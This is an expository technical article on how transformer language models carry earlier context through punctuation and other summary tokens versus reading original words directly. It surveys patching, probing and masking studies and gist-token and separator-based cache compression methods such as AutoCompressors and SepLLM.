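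The decoders did better with the artificial vectors than with the real ones. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, exact reconstruction rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the real vectors have the same structure plus noise, which the formula leaves out. That may be right, but the 96% doesn't measure what the period contains, because the researchers built $\hat{x}$ from the complete sentence, so it can restore words that the real vector had lost. The 71% measures what the decoder recovered from the model's own vectors.

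### Other tokens contain earlier text too

Periods are not the only tokens that contain earlier text. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how well the text before a token can be reconstructed from that token alone. They combined its vectors from all layers into a single vector $e_i$ and trained a copy of the original model to generate the preceding text from it. Their score for token $i$ is

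$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

so a low score means that the decoder assigns a high probability to the true text. They trained the decoder on simple material such as children's stories and textbook passages, and then scored fragments of Wikipedia articles.

In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, the earlier text could be recovered best, on average, from determiners such as "the" and from punctuation marks. Recovery also worked well from prepositions, while nouns were among the worst positions. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models may use these minor tokens to collect the content of the text.

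The result for determiners can't be explained as the summary of a finished unit, because "the" comes before its noun and usually in the middle of a clause, whereas a comma comes after its clause. A simpler explanation is that the model has to predict a noun after "the", and almost everything in the earlier text can help with that. At a noun, more of the vector may represent the noun itself and facts about it. Punctuation could have low scores for the same reason as determiners, since the start of a new clause is also hard to predict. The scores are also relative, so they rank the types of token but don't measure how many words could be recovered from the vector, or in which layer.

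McCoy and colleagues studied the same question by instead replacing a model's own vectors with artificial ones. They gave GPT-OSS-20b six kinds of task: arithmetic, logical deduction, predicting the output of computer code, and three ways of rewriting sentences, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. In every layer, they replaced the vector at each token of the problem and left the fixed instructions unchanged. Some of the artificial vectors contained only the token itself and its role. Others also contained every earlier token, each with its own role.

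When the vectors included all earlier tokens and the roles suited the task, the model performed almost normally, and its average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. Vectors that contained only the current token did worse in all six tasks, so GPT-OSS must depend on some tokens to carry information about others. The experiment doesn't establish that every token carries the whole text before it, because the researchers did not test how much of the earlier text they could recover from the vectors. Roles based on the structure of the task also beat purely positional ones here, so some of the grammar that seems missing at periods may be present at other tokens.

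### Deleting punctuation and function words

If commas and articles store context, models should perform worse without them. Razzhigaev and colleagues tested this by deleting such tokens from the input of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They evaluated the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong, where the model must find a few facts among up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant book text. Before the deletions, the models scored 36% to 43% on MMLU and 37% to 42% on BABILong. The table gives the range of losses across the four models.

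| Deleted from the input | Loss on MMLU, in points | Loss on BABILong, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 0.7 to 1.4 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
| Articles | 0.6 to 1.5 | −0.1 to 3.4 |
| Stopwords | 3.0 to 6.5 | 4.0 to 8.6 |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 4.0 to 7.9 | 4.4 to 9.8 |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 1.6 to 3.1 | 2.8 to 6.1 |

Punctuation mattered more in the long texts, which fits the idea that models rely on summaries when the facts are far away. But deleting punctuation can make the text ambiguous as well as remove a place to store information. Without its punctuation and stopwords, the start of the party prompt might read "John hates parties avoids whenever possible Mary loves parties never misses one". Nothing separates the two people, so a reader could take "whenever possible" to describe Mary. Stopwords also carry meaning, and many standard lists of them include "not".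 Training data contains little text like this, and unfamiliar input can lower accuracy by itself.

To limit the loss of meaning, Razzhigaev and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove stopwords and punctuation only where the meaning would stay the same. Accuracy still fell, but this method doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar text, and one result is evidence against storage as the main cause. On BABILong, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored lower after the selective deletions than after the deletion of all stopwords and punctuation (31.2% against 31.4%, and 30.8% against 32.2%). If the loss came from missing storage, removing fewer tokens should have done less harm.

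The model evidently doesn't always need the tokens from which earlier text is easy to recover. Determiners, which include articles, had some of the best reconstruction scores, yet deleting all articles lowered MMLU scores only slightly and made no real difference to Llama-3-8B's performance on BABILong.

A cleaner experiment would leave the punctuation in the text and change only what later positions can read from it. Tigges and colleagues did this by mean-ablating commas, and Bai and colleagues did it by hiding stopwords and punctuation from the new case. Both methods preserve the boundaries and wording for tokens before the intervention takes effect.

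### Why recoverable detail may go unused

McCoy and colleagues' decoders reconstructed every subject-verb-object sentence from the period's vector after the last layer. No later position can access this vector. The model uses it only to predict the token right after the period, which hardly requires every noun in the sentence.

Even in earlier layers, a decoder has advantages over the model's own attention heads. It uses the whole vector and is trained for a single purpose, while a head reduces the vector to far fewer numbers before copying anything and has to work for every text the model encounters. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments on periods explain how the new decoder behaves but leave open whether the language model uses the same information.

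They also rescaled every dimension to the same average and spread before training, so that a few very large values would not dominate the rest. They point out that the decoder could have learned this step itself, since it is linear. The model's own rescaling has the opposite effect when a period has massive activations, so a decoder might recover a whole sentence from a period that the attention heads can barely use.

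The effect of patching also depends on the task. A decoder might have perfectly distinguished two sentences of the same class at Gao and Gao's label positions, even though exchanging them barely changed the answer. To test whether a model uses information about the word "spy" at a period, an experimenter has to ask a question that depends on that word, such as "Who helped the poet?", and then replace the period's activations with those from a sentence about a captain.

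McCoy and colleagues ran a related test on GPT-OSS, with tasks that depend on individual words. They edited the model's vectors by subtracting the term for one word in its role and adding a different one. For example, in the problem −2 + 3 × −4, they changed the 3 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. When they edited every token that supposedly contained the old word, their 31 kinds of edit worked in 90% of cases on average.

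They then edited only the vectors at the word's own position and left its traces at all later tokens in place. When the edit replaced one word with another, this worked almost as well, and the model mostly used the new word despite the traces of the old one. Edits that changed a word's role, such as making "polite" describe the subject instead of the object, worked much less well when the researchers confined them to that word's position. GPT-OSS therefore seems to take a word's identity mainly from the word's own position, but to draw on many positions for how words relate to each other.

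## What later attention heads still read from the original words

McCoy and colleagues edited a word only at its own position, which is half of a comparison between the direct and relayed routes. The other half would edit only the traces of the word at later positions.

### Splitting an effect between the routes

Suppose two prompts differ only in whether John hates or loves parties. Let $Y$ be the model's preference for "nervous" over "excited" at the last position, in logits. Rewriting "hates" as "loves" in the text would change the comma too, because the comma attends to the verb. To separate the routes, the experimenter runs both prompts, stores the keys and values of the clause and the comma in every layer, and then repeats the first prompt with three different patches:

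1. Positions after the comma read the clause's keys and values from the second prompt and the comma's from the first. The fall in $Y$ is the direct part, $D$.
2. They read the comma's keys and values from the second prompt and the clause's from the first. The fall in $Y$ is the relayed part, $R$.
3. They read both from the second prompt. The fall in $Y$ is the total, $T$.

Whatever is left over, $I = T - D - R$, is the interaction. Three invented cases with the same total show how much it matters:

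| How later layers use the two sources | $D$ | $R$ | $T$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add them up | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Both must agree | 7 | 7 | 8 | −6 |

A statement such as "the comma carries five eighths of the effect" is valid only in the first case. In the second, the direct route has an effect of 1 if the experimenter starts from the first prompt, but $D + I = 7$ if the experimenter starts from the second prompt and restores the clause. Both figures are correct, and a careful study would report both. The comma experiment by Tigges and colleagues resembles the first case, since the separate effects of 38% and 37% add up to the joint 75%.

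The direct part includes everything that leaves the clause without passing through the comma, even if it passes through other positions first. For example, content that moves from "hates" to "feels" and then to "very" counts as direct. To exclude these indirect routes, the experimenter has to patch only what the last position reads and hold all the positions in between at their original values.

### Where interactions come from

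The softmax is one reason the two patches affect each other, because new keys at the clause change how much attention is left for the comma. Freezing the attention weights prevents this shift, but it also hides any effect carried by the keys. It would have made the relay through the keys in Gao and Gao's prompts almost undetectable.

Compensation is another cause. If heads that normally read "hates" lose their input and other heads compensate by reading more from the comma, $D$ comes out too small. $R$ comes out too small in the reverse case, and the missing amount appears in $I$. Compensation distorts the split less when the replacement heads read the same tokens as the original heads, because a patch to the clause then affects the replacements too.

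Two routes can also have opposite effects. If the relayed part is 8 and the direct part is −3, the total is 5 and the relay accounts for 160% of it, so percentages describe the result poorly in such cases.

### How a model copies a string

The best evidence for direct reading comes from copying. Suppose a prompt contains a directory with the entry "Priya Raman 4471", and later text repeats "Priya". To continue with "Raman", a model can use an induction head, a type of head that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. If each name and number is one token, the process has three steps:

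1. In an early layer, a head at "Raman" attends to the token before it and records there that "Priya" came first.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Priya" searches for a position that follows "Priya". Its query matches the key at "Raman".
3. The head copies the identity of "Raman" as a value, which raises the logit of "Raman".

The model then repeats the procedure from "Raman" and finds "4471". This involves a small relay, because the position of "Raman" holds information about its neighbour. But the head uses the relayed information only to find the right position, and then it copies the token there.

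If the directory lists two people called Priya, matching one token isn't enough to find the right entry. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) constructed a two-layer transformer that matches the last $n$ tokens instead. It can fail only when some run of $n$ tokens occurs twice. The probability of such a repeat in a random string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of $D$ is below $L^2 / D^n$. For 300 random letters, this bound is about 20% with $n = 4$ and 0.8% with $n = 5$.

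A transformer of about 160 million parameters trained to copy seems to have learned something similar. When repeated runs of letters were added to the test strings, its accuracy hardly changed for runs of up to four letters and began to fall at five.

### The limit on a summary of fixed size

Now suppose that later positions could read nothing of the directory except one summary of $B$ bits. The summary can take at most $2^B$ different values. A model that always picks the most probable token writes exactly one continuation from each value, so it can reproduce at most $2^B$ strings. There are $D^L$ possible strings of length $L$, which gives

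$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{2^B}{D^L}$$

To copy more than half of all strings of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$ tokens, a model needs a summary of at least $L \log_2 D - 1$ bits. Each additional token adds $\log_2 D$ bits, so a fixed-size summary fails once the strings are long enough. Jelassi and colleagues proved this for models that carry a fixed-size state from token to token instead of a growing cache. The same argument applies to a summary stored at a comma if the model can no longer attend to the words before it. An ordinary transformer avoids this limit because its cache grows with the text.

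A vector of 4,096 numbers has room for thousands of tokens, as the previous section calculated, so the storage limit doesn't explain why a model would copy a four-digit number directly from the original text. It is more relevant how models with a fixed-size state perform when they have to store much less than their limit. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba models, which have such a state, with Pythia transformers at sizes from roughly 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest Pythia copied passages of ordinary text much better than the largest Mamba, even though the large Mamba models had enough bits to store the passages. When the researchers shuffled the words, which makes text harder to compress, the largest Mamba could not copy any 300-token string. The smallest Pythia also looked up numbers better than the largest Mamba in phone books with 70 or more entries.

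In another of their tests, small models received a string and a short key and had to output the tokens that follow the key in the string. When the key came after the string, models with a fixed-size state did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the key came first, they did perfectly at every length tested, because they could ignore everything except the part they needed. A comma that summarizes part of a directory is like the models that received the key last if the question comes at the end. The causal mask prevents the comma from attending to the question, so it would have to store every number the user might ask for. This application to commas is an inference, because the experiment tested a different architecture.

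### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for copying heads in models from four families. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that required the model to repeat it. They counted a needle token as copied by a head if the head attended to it more than to any other token and the model produced that same token next. A head's score was the fraction of the needle's tokens it copied. The researchers called a head a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1, and only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified.

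Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, pushed every model's needle score below 50%, while masking random heads lowered it much less. The models left out parts of the needle when only the strongest heads were masked, and made up an answer when more were masked. When the models made up an answer, the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the text, which suggests that they had found nothing to copy and defaulted to the attention sink.

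Under this definition, a head that reads a whole sentence from its period would score zero, because the period isn't the next word of the answer. The experiment shows that models need direct reading to repeat a sentence exactly, but it could not have detected relays. *DySCO* (2026) uses a broader criterion from earlier work, which selects heads by how strongly they attend from a question to the relevant part of the context. This criterion could include heads that read summary positions, but it doesn't distinguish them from heads that read words.

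Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that the set of active heads keeps changing. Of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 238 copied from the needle at some point, but only about 13 did so at any one step. When the researchers masked five or more of the heads active at a step, between 4.5 and 7 of the model's 20 usual retrieval heads, on average, started copying in their place. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20 heads, which is more than are active at a typical step.

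The loss from masking a few heads understates what those heads normally contribute, because other heads compensate. This is less of a problem for measuring the split between routes. The replacement heads met the same definition, so they also attended to the needle's own tokens, and the compensation that Lin and colleagues counted stayed on the direct route. However, Lin and colleagues did not look for heads that switched to a summary position.

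### Copying a word without its spelling

Names and rare words often consist of several tokens, and a model can copy them in two ways. According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), token-level induction heads copy one token after another, while concept-level induction heads attend to the last token of a multi-token word and copy the word as a unit. The concept heads handle tasks such as translating single words, and the token heads are vital for copying nonsense strings, which have no meaning to copy.

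When the researchers removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. The last token of a word thus seems to hold enough information to recover the meaning, but not reliably the exact wording. This matters for a name such as "Raman", because any paraphrase of it is an error. The last token works like a summary position for a very short span.

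### Answer options that read the passage

Reading comprehension tests show a large effect in favour of relays. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and options. In the second order, the causal mask prevents the options from attending to the passage. To test whether this caused the drop, Ok and Lee returned to the passage-first order and blocked only the attention from the option tokens to the passage, so the last position could still attend to both.

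| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B, passage first | Passage first, options blocked from it | Passage last |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 39.78% | 30.88% | 33.79% |
| SciQ | 96.30% | 89.90% | 91.80% |
| RACE, middle school | 77.65% | 51.95% | 47.08% |
| RACE, high school | 73.87% | 49.60% | 48.23% |
| Average | 71.90% | 55.58% | 55.22% |

Blocking lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 16.32 points, to nearly the same level as when the passage came last. In neither case could the last position make up for the loss by reading the passage directly. Ok and Lee attribute this to the last position having to compare the passage with four options in a single pass. If so, positions after the passage that can do some of this work should help, and they do. Repeating the options after the passage raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 5.64 points. Letting the models reason in writing before they answered roughly halved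 the gap between the two orders, averaged over all 21 models.

The 16 points understate how much Llama relays. The question stood between the passage and the options, so the options could still pick up some of the passage from the question's tokens. Each option probably relays a judgement about how well it fits the passage, which would make it more like the filler dots in DeepSeek V3 than like a summary of the text.

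The patching results are less clear. Ok and Lee took the options' activations from runs with the passage first and inserted them, in the middle and later layers, into runs with the passage last. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points on average and by 16.6 in Qwen3-4B, but lowered it by 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B. The blocking experiment shows that Llama needs attention from the options to the passage, but patching doesn't show that the options' later activations are enough to restore the answer.

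The average loss from blocking across all models, 26.8 points, is harder to trust than Llama's. Blocking reduced Qwen2.5-3B's SciQ accuracy from 97.8% to 24.5%, which is no better than guessing. Yet the model scored 93.3% with the passage last, where the options cannot attend to the passage either. Blocking must have damaged something besides the flow of information from the passage, possibly the attention sink. Llama and Gemma prompts normally begin with a special start token, which would have stayed visible to the options, while Qwen prompts begin directly with the blocked text.

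### "Not" at the word it negates

Negation involves relaying information over a very short distance, from "not" to the word it negates. The right completion of "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" depends on both "not" and "amphibian". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared such prompts with versions that replaced "not" with "indeed". By layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier could tell the two versions apart almost perfectly from the activations at the last token of "amphibian".

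To find out when the last position needs earlier text, researchers restricted its attention to itself and the first token for a few layers at a time. Accuracy fell sharply when those layers were centred on layer 14. They then converted the attention layers' output into vocabulary tokens. In the middle layers, this output promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". A language model judge found such terms in at least one examined layer for over 80% of prompts.

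Together, these results suggest that the model combines "not" with the negated word at that word's position, and that heads near layer 14 carry the combination to the end. The experiments measured only parts of this. The classifier shows that "not" is present at "amphibian" but not that later heads use it there. The restriction on attention removed nearly all earlier positions at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. An output such as "solid" suggests that the negated word mattered, but a head that turns words into their opposites could produce it from "gas" alone, and other researchers have found such heads. Patching only the position of "gas" between the "not" and "indeed" versions would be a more direct test.

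Routes also conflict in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. It preferred the correct answer on only 50.5% of negated prompts, because attention in later layers promoted answers such as "frog". Restricting the last position's attention from a well-chosen layer onwards raised that share to 67.8%. Zhou and colleagues don't establish whether those later layers read the word "amphibian" directly, though that would be a natural explanation.

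### One token for a length

The evidence for relays is stronger for length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given length, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The number is one token and "-word" is the next. They replaced the residual stream at "-word" with the one from a prompt with a smaller number, and checked whether the model became more likely to end the sentence early. This worked from about layer 4 and largely stopped after layer 18. The number therefore reaches "-word" within the first few layers, and later positions have mostly finished reading it there by layer 18.

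Three heads in that layer keep reading from "-word" as the sentence grows. One copies most from it early in the sentence, one in the middle and one near the end. Their combined output is largest just before the target length. The researchers identified these heads by the size of their output, so the patching is stronger evidence for the token's role than for each head's.

In another experiment, no number appeared in the prompt. The model was given two random strings of equal length between backticks and had to predict where a third would end. Dunefsky and colleagues left the first two strings at 30, 40 or 50 characters but replaced all activations at their closing delimiters with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at nearly the shorter length.

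This patch is the second step of the split described above. It changes the summary position and holds the source tokens fixed. Because it produced almost the full effect, the direct route from the source tokens can add little unless it interacts with the route through the summary position. Punctuation also acts as a summary position in this 70-billion-parameter model, which is far larger than the one in the comma experiments, though here it summarizes length rather than meaning.

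### Which content takes which route

| Content | Route | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings and numbers | Direct | Recall collapses without heads that attend to the copied tokens | That summaries add little |
| Sentiment of a clause | Both | Patches to the words and the commas have similar effects | That other models behave alike |
| Fit between an option and a passage | Relayed through the option | Blocking the options lowers accuracy | That the option holds a judgement |
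| Negation | Relayed through the negated word | "Not" is present there | That later heads read it there |
| Length of a string | Relayed through the closing delimiter | Patching the delimiter changes the predicted length | That the characters themselves matter little |

Later heads appear to read the original word when a single token contains the relevant information, such as a surname or a group of digits. They appear to read a later position when the information depends on several tokens, as with a length or a negated phrase. This is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' finding that GPT-OSS reads a word's identity at the word itself but its relations from many positions.

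The rule is still an inference from separate studies. Studies of copying searched for heads that attend to the copied token, while studies of relays tested a chosen intermediate position, so each was likely to find the route it looked for. Sentiment is the only case in the table where both routes have been patched separately and together. If the rule is right, a model that discards the source tokens from its cache should lose names and numbers well before it loses the sentiment of a passage.

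## How gist tokens are trained to replace a span

In an ordinary model, later tokens can attend to an earlier clause directly, so the model doesn't have to compress the whole clause into the comma that follows it. Gist training uses an attention mask to block later tokens from attending to the source tokens, leaving only a few gist tokens visible. The source tokens can then affect later predictions only through the gist tokens, so training the model to predict the later text also trains it to store the necessary content in them.

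### The gist mask

Suppose a gist token follows "John hates parties", and the text continues with "Mary loves". Each row of the table shows which tokens one position can attend to.

| | John | hates | parties | gist | Mary | loves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **John** | ✓ | | | | | |
| **hates** | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| **parties** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| **gist** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| **Mary** | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | |
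| **loves** | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The causal mask alone would allow 21 pairs of positions. The gist mask blocks six of these, marked ✗. This attention blocking applies throughout training, so the weights can adapt to it.

Once the model has processed the gist token, no later position can attend to the three source tokens, so the software can delete their keys and values. This shrinks the cache from six entries to three in every layer. Without a gist token, the same text would need five entries. In general, $n$ source tokens, $k$ gist tokens and $m$ later tokens need $k + m$ entries instead of $n + m$. Papers usually report the compression ratio $n/k$, which leaves out the $m$ later tokens. In this example the ratio is 3, but the gist token only reduces the cache from five entries to three.

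The mask forces the gist token to replace the span, whereas an ordinary comma doesn't have to replace the text before it. If the model can still answer a question about John's attitude to parties with the span masked, it must have got the answer from the gist token, unless the answer can be inferred from the visible text.

### Three designs from 2023

Three designs from 2023 established the approach but are now mainly of historical interest. *UniGist* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the variant that had proved most effective since then. This variant spreads gist tokens throughout a long text and keeps their keys and values in every layer.

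Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, compressed instructions. Each of their training examples has an instruction $t$, such as "Translate this to French", sometimes an input $x$, such as "The cat", and an answer $y$. They put between one and ten gist tokens after the instruction and blocked the input and the answer from attending to the instruction itself. The model with gist tokens, $p_G$, should then answer like a model that reads the full instruction, $p_{LM}$:

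$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}_{t,x}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p_{LM}(y \mid t, x)\,\|\,p_G(y \mid G(t), x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $G(t)$ is the keys and values at the gist tokens, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the second distribution of answers is from the first. In practice, the researchers approximated this objective by training the model to predict answers written by versions of GPT-3. The procedure is ordinary instruction training with a different mask, so it needs no extra compute for training.

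One gist token worked about as well as several. On hand-written instructions, one token replaces an average of 26, a compression ratio of 26. ChatGPT compared answers from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gist model with those from a control model trained without the mask, where a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The gist model won 45.8% of comparisons, against 22.2% for a model that never received the instruction and 24.6% for one that received a single keyword from it. Human judges gave the gist model a 52.3% win rate on a sample of 100 instructions. Compared with caching the full instruction, the gist token made each step only about 1% faster, because processing 26 cached tokens already takes little compute. The main benefit is that the same memory can hold 26 times as many instructions.

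Long documents need a way to pass on many summaries. In *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts* (Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues, 2023), models called AutoCompressors read a document in segments of up to 2,048 tokens. Fifty special tokens at the end of each segment produce 50 summary vectors, a ratio of about 40. All later segments receive these vectors as input but never the original words, so no special mask is necessary. The training objective is ordinary next-token prediction with the summaries added:

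$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,\,t} \log p\big(x_{i,t} \mid x_{i,<t},\, \sigma_{<i}\big)$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of segment $i$, $x_{i,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it in the same segment, $\sigma_{<i}$ is the set of summary vectors from all earlier segments, and $N$ is the total number of tokens.

Mu and colleagues' gist tokens pass on keys and values from every layer. An AutoCompressor passes on only the output of its last layer, which it feeds back into the first layer, so it can use all its layers to write a summary and again to read it. Its summary vectors also take much less storage. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, a summary vector contains 4,096 numbers, compared with 262,144 in the keys and values of one gist token.

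With Llama-2-7B, 150 summary vectors of 6,144 earlier tokens lowered perplexity on the next segment from 5.40 to 5.07. A model with full attention to the same tokens reached 4.76, so the summaries provided about half of that improvement. Full attention to 512 tokens of plain text helped about as much as the summaries, reaching 5.06.

Chevalier and colleagues also compressed worked examples for eleven classification and question-answering tasks. The best of three summaries outperformed 750 tokens of uncompressed examples on eight tasks, but two of the summaries covered two or three times as many examples as the uncompressed prompt. The summary that covered 750 tokens of examples outperformed the uncompressed prompt on only five tasks.

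The third design trains an encoder to reproduce the text. Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, left the original model unchanged as the decoder and trained a LoRA-adapted copy as the encoder. The encoder reads a text $w_1, \ldots, w_L$ followed by $k$ memory tokens, and its outputs at those tokens, $\tilde m_1, \ldots, \tilde m_k$, replace the text in the decoder's input. Two objectives guide the first stage of training, one for reproducing the text and one for continuing it:

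$$\mathcal{L}_{AE} = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_L \mid \tilde m_1, \ldots, \tilde m_k)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{LM} = -\log P(w_{L+1}, \ldots, w_{L+N} \mid \tilde m_1, \ldots, \tilde m_k)$$

A second stage trains the encoder on questions and requests about the text. At the standard ratio of 4, which turns 512 tokens into 128 vectors, the decoder could reproduce texts of up to about 300 tokens almost perfectly. It was less successful at answering questions and requests from the vectors. GPT-4 judged answers that Llama-2-7b-chat gave from the 128 vectors against answers the same model gave from the original text. It preferred the answers from the vectors in 19.6% of cases and those from the text in 45.4%, with the rest tied.

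*Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors* (2025) questions whether the encoder should be trained to reproduce the text, arguing that this objective preserves every token regardless of its importance. Training on questions teaches the encoder to keep what someone is likely to ask about. The loss is $-\log P(A \mid \tilde M, Q)$ for an answer $A$, a question $Q$ and a compressed text $\tilde M$. The second stage of Ge and colleagues' training already uses a loss of this form. *KV-Distill* (2025) reports that Ge and colleagues' method still performs worse than uncompressed text on practical tasks and does poorly at high compression ratios.

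### Anchors at natural boundaries

Text already contains tokens where content may collect, so a model could learn to use these instead of new ones. *Anchor-based Large Language Models* (2024) builds on Wang and colleagues' work on label words. It continues a model's pretraining with a mask that forces the content of each sequence into its last token, the anchor. Afterwards, only each sequence's anchor stays in the cache.

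*Anchor Attention, Small Cache* (2024) reports that line breaks make up 78.2% of the positions where attention concentrates in CodeLlama-7B, a model for writing code. Keeping only these natural anchors would lose the other 21.8%, so the method adds an artificial anchor for each line of code and trains it to collect the context.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *SepLLM*, tested how far ordinary separators can go, both with and without retraining. They had noticed that commas, periods and line breaks in Llama-3-8B-Instruct receive more attention than nouns and verbs, though attention sinks would too. In SepLLM, each token can attend to three groups of earlier tokens:

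- the first three or four tokens of the text, which serve as attention sinks
- all separators, of which the standard version has nine kinds
- the nearest $n$ tokens, whatever they are

### SepLLM without retraining

Chen and colleagues first applied this mask to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without changing its weights. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using eight worked examples in the prompt, and on MMLU, using five. As controls, they removed the separators, replaced them with extra neighbouring tokens, or kept every fourth token instead.

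| Visible besides the first tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K cache | MMLU accuracy | MMLU cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.8% | 100% | 65.7% | 100% |
| 256 neighbours and all separators | 77.2% | 47% | 64.7% | 45% |
| 256 neighbours and every fourth token | 72.7% | 49% | 62.9% | 53% |
| 380 neighbours | 70.9% | 48% | 63.4% | 53% |
| 256 neighbours | 69.7% | 26% or 32% | 62.1% | 38% |

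The model relies mostly on the neighbouring tokens. With only these and the first three tokens, it kept about 90% of its original GSM8K score. Adding the separators recovered 7.5 of the 8.1 points it had lost. Separators did much better than extra neighbours or evenly spaced tokens that took up the same amount of cache, so they preserve useful information from the older text better than arbitrary tokens do.

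The compression is milder than "one token per clause" may suggest. Chen and colleagues give two figures for the smallest GSM8K cache, and only 32% fits the other rows of their table. At 32%, the average text would be about 800 tokens long, with some 550 of them outside the window of neighbours. The cache keeps about 125 separators from those 550 tokens, a compression ratio of just over 4.

GSM8K was also a fairly easy test for the separators. A window of 256 tokens probably covers the current problem and most of the model's own solution, so the separators mainly replace the worked examples. Bai and colleagues found that models rely heavily on the template tokens of such examples, and many of those tokens are separators. Keeping the separators could therefore help by preserving the examples' format as well as their content. Patching the separators between prompts with the same format but different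 examples would distinguish these two effects, but Chen and colleagues did not run this test.

The type of separator matters more than the number. Accuracy on GSM8K was 76.7% with four kinds of separator and 70.7% with two, although the two extra kinds take up only 1.5% of the cache, or about a dozen tokens per text. Separators have only a small advantage over methods that select tokens by how much attention they receive. Three such methods scored between 75.8% and 76.5% with almost the same amount of cache.

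Separators are far less effective when the model has to recall details from distant text. In *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs*, Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov (2025) tested SepLLM without retraining on a recall task with texts of up to 4,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 100% with its full cache and 10% with SepLLM. We would expect this drop if later heads normally copy names and numbers from the original words.

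Chen and colleagues reported better results on a similar test, where SepLLM found a hidden sentence in most cases. But their Llama-3 version used 2,048 neighbouring tokens and full attention in four layers. Heads in those layers could read the hidden sentence directly, so the test doesn't show that SepLLM's separators stored it.

### SepLLM with retraining

On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did about as well with SepLLM as with full attention, even before retraining. By the stricter of two scoring rules, it scored 77.3% with full attention, 77.2% with SepLLM and no retraining, and 77.6% after 200 steps of fine-tuning with the SepLLM mask. The base model scored 54.4% with full attention and 56.0% with SepLLM after 500 steps of fine-tuning. The full-attention versions apparently were not fine-tuned this way, so the small gains may come from the extra data.

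Chen and colleagues also trained models of 160 million parameters from scratch. The table shows their perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a short passage.

| Training setup | Cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 34.8 |
| 64 neighbours, no separators | 15% | 44.0 |
| 64 neighbours and separators | 25% | 40.1 |
| The same, with full attention in the first and last layers | 38% | 33.4 |
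| 128 neighbours and separators | 32% | 30.2 |

Adding separators lowered perplexity by 4 points, and adding another 64 neighbouring tokens lowered it by 10 more while using less additional cache. So even after 300 billion tokens of training with the mask, separators did not replace nearby words. LAMBADA favours neighbouring tokens, however, because a window of 128 tokens often covers the whole passage. During training, SepLLM reached the same loss as full attention with 28% less computation.

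A version of SepLLM for endless text processed 4 million tokens of books with at most 324 cache entries. Its perplexity was 33.9, compared with 36.1 for the method of Xiao and colleagues, which keeps only the first and most recent tokens. This version keeps at most 64 separators and discards older ones, so it can process text indefinitely but has no access to most of the earlier text.

### Gist tokens at the ends of sentences

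Tarasov and colleagues inserted between one and eight gist tokens after every period, exclamation mark and question mark. Ordinary tokens can attend to earlier words in their own sentence and to the gist tokens of all earlier sentences. Unlike SepLLM's mask, this one has no window of neighbours that extends into the previous sentence, so the first word of a new sentence gets all its context from gist tokens.

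The objective is next-token prediction, with no reconstruction loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, C)\right]$$

where $C$ is the compressed context and the mask limits which of the earlier tokens $x_{<t}$ the model can read directly.

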